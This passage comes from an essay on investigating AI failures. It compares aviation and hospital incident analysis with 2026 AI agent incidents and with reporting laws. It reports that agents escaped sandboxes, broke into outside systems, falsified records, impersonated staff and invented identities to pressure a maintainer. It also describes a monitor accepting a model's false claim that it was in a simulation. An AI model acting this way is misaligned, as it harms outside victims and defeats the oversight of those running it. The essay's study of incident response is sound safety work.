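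The three investigators could not have read everything even with more time, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the material, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages, but it made mistakes, including once overlooking a large amount of data and once reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

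More worryingly, the AI analysis tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that even the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. A second model from another developer might have caught some of its errors, though both could have missed some of the same ones. OpenAI would also have had to let a competitor's model read confidential material.

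OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, the removals did not affect anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the computing credits. They acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but investigators would not depend on a company's invitation if they had a legal right to the records, as some reformers propose.

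## Whether investigating failures prevents later ones

An investigation makes AI systems safer only if it leads to a change that works. The most direct test is whether failures recur, meaning that a later failure has the same underlying cause as an earlier one. AI companies have not been publishing investigations long enough to provide much evidence, so most of the evidence comes from industries that have studied their failures for decades.

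### Aviation's record

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated the risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide. The risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a decrease of about 39 times.

Independent investigators contributed to this. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions. The airline and the manufacturer send experts to help gather facts, but the board decides the probable cause. American law bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the government has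 to reply within 90 days to those it receives, and the board publicly records what happened to each one.

The history of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, shows that investigating crashes can help prevent later ones, but that this can take years. In June 1975 an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in a thunderstorm near Kennedy airport in New York, killing 113 people. The meteorologist Ted Fujita studied the crash and concluded that a small, violent burst of sinking air had driven the plane down. Other meteorologists were sceptical. Similar bursts brought down two more American airliners, in 1982 and 1985, killing about 290 people. The regulator then required airlines to fit warning equipment, airports installed radar that could detect the bursts, and pilots practised escaping from them in simulators. The last fatal crash of this kind involving an American airliner was in 1994.

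Fujita had identified the danger almost twenty years earlier, but pilots also needed the radar and the training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to him. The same problem applies to the whole industry, because jet engines became more reliable and regulators became stricter over the same decades. If better technology made deaths ten times rarer and lessons from crashes made the remainder four times rarer, the total improvement would be fortyfold, which is close to what happened. Many other combinations would fit equally well, and there is no airline industry without investigators to compare with this one.

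The record of crashes from a particular cause is better evidence of whether investigations prevent failures than the overall death rate. After the Aloha accident, investigators identified a new danger, engineers corrected it, and that kind of crash stopped. In such cases, the investigation very probably helped.

### Airlines and rockets

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) compared American commercial airlines that had accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose past failures had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates than those whose failures had similar causes. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes make it harder to settle for a simple explanation such as pilot error, so people investigate further.

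This mainly benefited specialist airlines, which offered a narrower range of services. Generalist airlines instead improved through other airlines' experience and general advances in technology. The same accident report may therefore be more useful to some organisations than to others.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined orbital launch attempts worldwide. They separated each organisation's past successes from its past failures and estimated how each affected the chance that a later launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

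Neither study measured investigation itself. A failed launch leads to an inquiry, but it also frightens managers, brings in money for repairs and pauses further launches, and any of these could reduce later failures. Organisations that kept failing may also have lost their customers and stopped launching, which would make the survivors seem to have learned more than they did. The two studies are therefore stronger evidence that organisations improve after failures than that investigations cause the improvement.

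The investigation of the space shuttle *Columbia* accident helped NASA prevent an exact repeat, but the more general danger of foam breaking off the fuel tank remained. In October 2002, foam broke off the tank during the launch of *Atlantis* and hit one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. This time NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two years, and investigators made 29 recommendations. NASA removed the part that had shed the foam. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flights again.

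### Repeated events in hospitals

Hospitals adopted root-cause analysis from other industries, with less encouraging results. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses of serious events conducted over eight years at a large American teaching hospital. Only 106 proposed any solutions. Of their 731 proposals, 20% were training, 19.6% were process changes and 15.2% were reminders of existing policy. Several types of event happened again despite repeated analyses.

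Safety specialists regard training and reminders as weak remedies because they depend on people remembering and having time to do the right thing. A stronger remedy makes the mistake difficult or impossible. At the dental practice, renaming the two Dr Shahs in the calendar would be a stronger remedy than reminding the receptionist to give first names.

But the analyses may have prevented some events even though others recurred. Suppose surgeons at a hospital would have left instruments inside 20 patients over eight years, and the hospital's analyses prevented half of these mistakes. A reviewer could still list the other ten as failures to learn. Kellogg and colleagues had no similar hospital without root-cause analysis for comparison, so their evidence about weak remedies is better than their evidence about whether the analyses reduced recurrence.

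*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons why investigations may not prevent later failures. The name "root cause analysis" encourages people to look for a single cause. Hospital investigators often have little time or training, and colleagues with something to lose may influence the report. Each analysis usually covers one event in one hospital, so nobody sees the pattern across many. Some causes are outside the hospital's control. A hospital can tell its nurses to be careful with two drugs in similar packets, but only the manufacturers can redesign the packets. Similarly, if the dental practice's agent guesses because of how the model was trained, only the developer can change the training.

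### Where lessons get lost

Cook's warning about hindsight has some experimental support. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases and varied only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points. An investigator who judges a decision by its outcome is likely to blame someone for a choice that was reasonable at the time and miss what made it seem reasonable.

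People who expect blame also have a reason to keep quiet. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report on an AI failure would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it states what the company knew and when. AI companies don't have the legal protection that American law gives to air accident reports.

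Investigators may also stop at the first plausible cause. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. The obvious remedy would have been to cut off internet access, and the investigation could have ended there.

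Later, Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was reckless about possible harm. Its researchers admit they relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. They looked for the origin of the behaviour in training but could not identify a single root cause.

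The second explanation calls for different remedies, such as changes to training and better monitoring. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the incident records. One type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model insisted in writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted the claim. An investigation that stopped at the first explanation would have given Anthropic no reason to worry about this weakness.

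Retraining works differently for AI than for hospital staff. A nurse may forget a training session or leave for another job, while a change to a model affects every copy and lasts until the developer replaces the model. But the new model may lack the correction, so developers have to test for the old failure again.

Finally, organisations may not act on what they learn. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre whose flight-software department supports about 15 missions. They found that engineers learned from failures informally and inconsistently, although they had expected good habits there because software failures could be so costly. People lacked time, documents were scattered, and knowledge disappeared when colleagues left. The engineers also described recurring failures.

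The study included five further interviews at other organisations to check whether the findings applied elsewhere. The sample is small, and two of the ten engineers at the centre also co-authored the paper. Interviews can show how people think lessons are lost, but not how much a better process would reduce failures.

A calculation shows why follow-up matters. Suppose investigators find the important causes of 80% of failures, recommend an effective remedy for half of those, and see the organisation adopt half of these remedies. The share of failures that lead to an effective change is

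0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%

This would rise to 25% if investigators found the causes every time, or to 40% if the organisation adopted every effective remedy. An organisation with many unread reports may therefore gain more by acting on them than by making its next investigation more thorough. Babcock & Wilcox, for example, could have acted on the Davis-Besse memo.

### OpenAI in July and September

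Soon after the Hugging Face attack, another incident tested what OpenAI had learned from it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot on the internet.

In July, OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the break-in. In September, its monitoring raised its most serious alert about 12 minutes after the agent first received an answer from outside, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. By this measure, detection was more than 800 times faster.

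OpenAI had become much better at noticing a problem, but the people who noticed this one still could not stop the agent promptly. According to OpenAI, the alert should have ended the training run automatically, but that mechanism failed and staff were confused about whether the run had stopped. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reports that the run continued for two and a half hours. That was far longer than the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August for ruling out a false alarm.

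The difference in detection times doesn't establish that the July investigation caused the improvement, because the incidents were very different. July involved hundreds of agents in a hacking test, while September involved one agent doing a search. The July delay of nine days also depends on which event it is counted from. Counted from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the shared service, it is eight weeks. The September figure also depends on the starting point, because OpenAI later found earlier attempts by agents to reach outside services, some of which its monitoring had underrated in seriousness. One of its monitoring systems did not cover this training environment.

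Chance could also produce this result. Suppose half of OpenAI's incidents have always come to light within an hour and half have taken days. Two incidents picked at random would then have a 25% chance of being a slow one followed by a fast one. The comparison also leaves out the slowest cases, because an undiscovered incident has no detection time.

Even if detection improved, it would be hard to tell why, because OpenAI had changed its monitoring, its staff's instructions and its network restrictions within a few weeks, and everyone there was presumably more alert. Staged escapes would provide better evidence. If staff secretly staged 20 escapes before a change and 20 after it, and the monitors caught 10 of the first group and 19 of the second, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

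The September incident was a recurrence only if the cause is described broadly. The agent used a different route from the one used in July and did not join other agents in an attack. But in both cases, agents that could not complete a task with the tools they had looked for other tools, and the barriers did not stop them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the security upgrades made after July as insufficient.

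Training may have played a different role this time. OpenAI had found that earlier training sometimes rewarded cheating, but *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that in September the reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour, so correcting the reward in this run would not have been enough. OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused work involving tools on its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety nonprofit, asked whether the company would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and resume.

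### Whether lessons reached other organisations

One company's lesson quickly reached another. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Within nine days, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, reported the three break-ins and urged other companies to do the same.

That search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting records to share with METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in the other three cases. The same outside partner had built all four exercises, and in each one a configuration mistake had left internet access open. If someone had investigated the January incident when it happened, Anthropic and its partner might have prevented the other three.

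The partner's own review, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, shows that one of the other mistakes was ordinary. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for an exercise without realising that it matched a real web address. A firm that builds tests for several AI companies can spread such a mistake to all of them, but can also correct it for all of them at once. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

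Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and began looking for less serious cases, several of which it disclosed on 9 October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form had instead found and submitted the real one. The State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications and processed none of them. Another model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic has since restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

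The false tip went out on 18 July. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. PJ Media dates 19 of the visa applications to August 2025. If that is right, they went unnoticed for more than a year.

These disclosures also show why the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of learning. Anthropic's search found old failures, so anyone counting incidents by announcement date would conclude that failures increased after the company began investigating. Researchers have to count incidents by when they happened and account for how thoroughly each period was searched.

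Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's newer models behave better. In an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the biased reasoning behind the incident had generally been declining across Anthropic's released models since the Claude 4 series, a trend Anthropic tentatively attributes to changes in training. There is little reason to think the investigation caused the improvement it measured.

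OpenAI's disclosure did not prevent a similar incident at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in the institute's tests went beyond their limits. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, but they were connected, and most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent running on Mythos 5. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Mythos 5 invented identities during the tests to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. This is only weak evidence that organisations don't learn from one another, because the incident began four days after OpenAI's announcement and more than a month before its full report.

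An incident in October is harder to excuse. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked about 40 of them to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, the research organisation they targeted, did not independently verify this. On 20 October the agents began probing Epoch's live website for passwords and confidential records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours they made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and sent 487 messages, some of which impersonated Epoch's staff.

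By then, the investigations of the Hugging Face attack had been public for almost two months. They had linked impossible tasks and persistence to agents' attempts to get around their limits. Trajectory Labs was familiar with the idea, since its experiment tested the same connection, but it did not take the corresponding precaution and let agents under those conditions reach an outsider's website without the outsider's consent.

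Trajectory Labs noticed the attacks when it read the agents' records, told Epoch the next morning and moved the test to a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents identified the site as a copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, but an agent found another. A further network restriction also failed to keep the agents off the real site. Each fix closed the latest route, but the agents still had an impossible task and instructions not to stop.

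Epoch agreed to take part in more experiments from 26 October, and agents reached its website again. Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Both organisations later published reports, which Neely (2026) describes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory Labs admitted that supervision had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testing firms obtain informed consent beforehand, monitor agents during a test and report fully afterwards. Other testing firms are not yet required to read these reports. Neely thinks that future regulations will draw on documents like them, although he concedes that two reports are a thin basis.

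## Whether AI safety research has neglected post-incident analysis

The detailed investigations of 2026 followed years of complaints that AI safety researchers paid too little attention to failures that had already happened. "Neglect" could mean that few people publish on incidents or investigate them for a living, that investigators lack shared methods or can't get the evidence, or that their lessons are ignored. Researchers can't fix all of these problems. For example, they can't study training records that a company keeps private, and Babcock & Wilcox failed to act on the Davis-Besse memo even though an engineer had already done the research.

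### Complaints from 2019 to 2026

Baggili and Behzadan observed in 2019 that most AI safety work aimed to prevent unsafe behaviour. Developers had tools for debugging their own models, but investigators lacked methods for establishing the cause of a failure in a way that a court would accept. Baggili and Behzadan proposed a discipline called AI forensics to develop such methods. They thought that AI safety researchers and digital forensics experts were not working together, but the survey they cited for this measured how competent forensic practitioners felt in data science, which is weak evidence about collaboration.

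In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) credited safety researchers with progress on problems such as teaching models human preferences, but found little work that used public records of real failures. To demonstrate such work, they had experts label the purpose, technology and likely technical causes of 41 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 12.4% of its contents at the time. The experts gave each incident almost four causes on average, but marked 51% of their labels as "potential" rather than "known" because outsiders seldom learn exactly what went wrong.

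In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still called incident analysis "nascent". They found that, unlike older hazardous industries, AI had no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses. A month later, Dehghantanha and Homayoun concluded that AI forensics had fragmented since 2019. One group catalogued the records that a particular AI agent leaves, another built tools to reconstruct the state of a failed model, and others worked on ways to tell whether one model derives from another. Each project covered one type of system or one stage of an investigation, and no common procedure connected them.

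All four teams were proposing a way to fill the gap they described, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Their judgements also come from reading the literature, not from counting papers, staff or funding. Counts would help, but someone would first have to decide which work is prevention and which is post-incident analysis. Anthropic was investigating an incident when it reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its break-in, but it was working on prevention when it tested new monitors on the same records. A lopsided count wouldn't prove neglect either, just as employing far more mechanics than crash investigators doesn't mean that airlines neglect crash investigation.

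### What researchers have done with incidents

People have been collecting reports of AI incidents for years. The AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, accept reports from the public, and the OECD's monitor finds incidents in news coverage. Researchers have used these collections to study which harms recur, who takes responsibility afterwards, and which harms developers failed to anticipate.

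Work on responding to incidents and finding their causes has also grown since 2023. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2023 framework for responding to incidents involving advanced models and a 2024 experiment in which Mylius used language models to suggest causes from incident reports and arrange those causes in fault trees. In 2025 the OECD published 29 criteria for reporting an incident, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* presented its checklist of causes. Most of this work appeared after Pittaras and McGregor made their complaint.

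But most of this work records and classifies incidents. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but will rarely find out how its developer trained it. Wei and Heim write that the public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident and get too little support from companies and governments. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast this with an American database of dam failures, which receives material from federal programmes, dam engineers and their professional organisations.

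Company records wouldn't be enough on their own either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms are visible only to the person affected, such as the dental patient who waits another week in pain.

Anyone could have read the public incident records and labelled their causes without permission, so this work is the fairest test of whether researchers themselves neglected incidents. Pittaras and McGregor had covered an eighth of the database by late 2022 and were ready to continue, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody had applied any classification scheme to the whole of it by 2026. That looks like neglect, though perhaps a sensible kind, because if half the labels are guesses, labelling hundreds more news reports would add many more guesses.

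### Failures that researchers cause on purpose

A defender of the field could reply that safety researchers routinely investigate failures before anyone gets hurt. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Other researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, then study how the model behaves or test whether colleagues can find the flaw.

Suppose an engineer secretly trains a copy of the scheduling agent to give the best appointments to patients who pay privately, then asks ten teams to find out why the calendar looks odd. If seven teams identify the hidden preference, she has measured how well their methods work. Nobody can measure this after a real incident, because there is no known answer to check the findings against. Such exercises develop the skills that Baggili and Behzadan wanted, at no risk to patients.

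Dehghantanha and Homayoun think this is only part of the job. Red-teaming shows how systems can fail, but it does not reconstruct what happened in a particular case from evidence that others may challenge. The ten teams have complete records and a flaw that somebody designed to be found. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to deal with agents that falsified records and a main model they could not run, and they also had to explain human decisions. Studying a flawed model in a laboratory would not have shown them why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. Safety researchers have studied the model's part in failures much more than the organisation's.

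### Barriers that researchers can't remove

Outsiders often can't study an incident because the company involved holds the evidence. The METR and Redwood investigators saw OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI invited them, and on terms it had agreed to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI developers have no standard procedure for giving evidence to an outside investigator. Wei and Heim add that developers have been reluctant to share technical details such as training data, and that competition between them may discourage voluntary reporting.

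Independent researchers take a legal risk when they report a flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that the law doesn't protect independent testing of AI systems and that no central body passes on what testers find. Many researchers therefore say nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel call for legal protection for good-faith research, rewards for reported flaws, and a coordination centre to send each report to every affected company.

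Fear of liability also affects companies' own records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they expect a court to see what they write. Even an investigator with full legal powers would then have few records to examine.

Researchers have more control over shared methods, and here the complaint of neglect is still largely justified. NIST, the American standards agency, has long published guidance on cyber incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants to find out what AI would change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants found conventional monitoring could miss changes in a model's behaviour, and that incidents were hard to reproduce. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the plans that followed in November to extend NIST's main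 guidance to AI, possibly with a separate part on malfunctions and misuse, and to work out what logs and forensic evidence companies should keep.

"Neglect" therefore describes the field in 2019 fairly well, and it still describes the state of shared methods. It is a poor explanation for the shortage of detailed investigations in 2026, because a law could give researchers access to companies' logs but more interest in incidents would not.

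### What companies have to report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no American federal law clearly requires an AI company to disclose that its agents have broken out of a test. Some states and the European Union do have reporting laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

| Law | Deadline for a report | When it applies |
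|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| **EU AI Act**, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| **California**, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
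| **New York**, RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| **Illinois**, SB 315 | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties that EU law sets for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The EU requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list what the term covers: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. An event qualifies in California if

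- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such deception.

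### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. This may be because California law reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents took private code and data, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries.

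The rule on deception comes closest to applying. Many agents tried to falsify records to fool a grader, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. But to count, the deception would also have had to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI says the logs its monitors use were unaffected.

Three of the four conditions depend on harm that has already happened. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, even if the agents' behaviour and the failed safeguards had been identical. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition, so a company could comply with all three laws without reporting any of these breakouts.

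EU law is not much clearer. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably wasn't a "serious incident", since it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Even for incidents that qualify, GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share their lessons with one another.

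Laws aimed at frontier developers also don't cover failures of models that people download and run themselves. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this danger more worrying than the summer's escapes. The developer of a downloaded model may have no record of what it did, so they want independent reporting that also covers open models and agents.

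### Reporting systems in nine industries

Legislators who want to improve these laws can draw on other industries' long experience with incident reporting. Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and health care. They found that a single system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment discourages reports. An industry may therefore need a separate system for each.

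The aviation reporting system that Perrow admired is meant to help people learn from incidents. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports, of which there have been more than two million. American railways copied the system, also with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI companies may behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

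Compulsory reporting can reduce harm too. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to a state's attorney general. The threat of exposure may have made companies more careful. But some states exempted stolen data that was encrypted, and companies exploited this by not reporting thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves much more room for interpretation.

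Wei and Heim also argue for including near misses, because most safety incidents do no harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system that covered only major harm would miss more than 99% of the incidents it could learn from.

The usual objection to reporting near misses is the workload. The dental agent handles a million tasks a day. Suppose safeguards block an action in one of every 10,000, which makes 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. At 20 minutes each, writing them up would take about 12,000 hours, the working time of about seven people. If the company counted them automatically and wrote up only one in a hundred, one person could do the work in about three weeks. A legislature can therefore require companies to count near misses without making them investigate each one, as long as it defines which are serious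 enough for a full report.

Wei and Heim did not weigh the total costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits, so their comparison is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

### Voluntary sharing

Companies have proposed sharing lessons voluntarily. On 4 August 2026, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, analyse them together without assigning blame, and turn the findings into tests and guidance that others could use. No single company would control the conclusions. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, on 14 September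 (Linux Foundation, 2026).

Companies might be more willing to take part if the process were confidential, but outsiders could not then check SAFE's conclusions. The railways' experience suggests that many companies might not join, and those with the most embarrassing incidents have the least reason to.

Neely is more optimistic about voluntary disclosure. He points out that insurers paid for ship inspections through Lloyd's Register long before governments regulated shipping, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. He thinks Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI were candid about October's attacks because each knew the other would publish.

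That pressure works only if the other side knows about the incident. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the notice at 84 days after the breach. A victim that kept its logs for only 60 days would have deleted the record of the break-in before the notice arrived.

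### The American guidance of 16 October

NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten recommended practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. They define a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would count.

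NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued voluntary practices that ask companies to preserve models, logs and test environments for investigators, look for root causes, and strengthen their controls before restarting an agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also include sharing details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and telling the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

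The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker induces. If a patient hid an instruction in an email and the dental agent obeyed it by cancelling everyone's appointments, that would not count. The distinction is reasonable, since the remedies may differ, but the dental practice might not know about the hidden instruction until someone investigated. Companies would do better to preserve the same evidence in both cases and classify the event later.

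TechRadar's article objects that the guidance is written for AI companies and overlooks their victims. By its count, four companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The writer co-founded a company that sells security services, so he has an interest in the measures he recommends to potential victims. Still, the victim's logs may be the only evidence the agent could not have altered.

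The White House may go further. In October its Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. In early November, Hoefer described that process as still in preparation.

### Compulsory reports and independent investigators

GovAI proposes seven changes to the existing laws. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. They would also preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Independent investigators would examine cases that were serious enough, and someone would check that developers carried out their plans to fix failures and shared the lessons. GovAI also suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early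 and candidly.

The October guidance already covers near misses, testing and the preservation of evidence, so it overlaps with several of these recommendations. However, it leaves the investigation to the company, whose staff know the system best but also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their September proposal. The investigator could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden, it would investigate only after a clearly defined trigger and keep to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information. One agency would have priority, so a company wouldn't face several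 investigations of the same event.

Duplication is a realistic worry. Wei and Heim found that 22 federal agencies already had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them overlapping. A new investigator could add to the confusion unless Congress also decided which existing reports it would replace.

Liability is harder to resolve. As Hoefer warned, a candid report helps plaintiffs as well as engineers. In a survey of health-care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But a broad safe harbour could protect a reckless company from the people it harmed. Congress could follow the rule for air accidents, which keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages but lets victims prove what happened with other evidence.

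Companies may also currently face less legal risk than they fear. Fischer and Presta explain that America's main computer-crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for their agents' hacking. If so, a safe harbour would give companies relatively little new protection, and Congress could reasonably ask for full access to their records in return.

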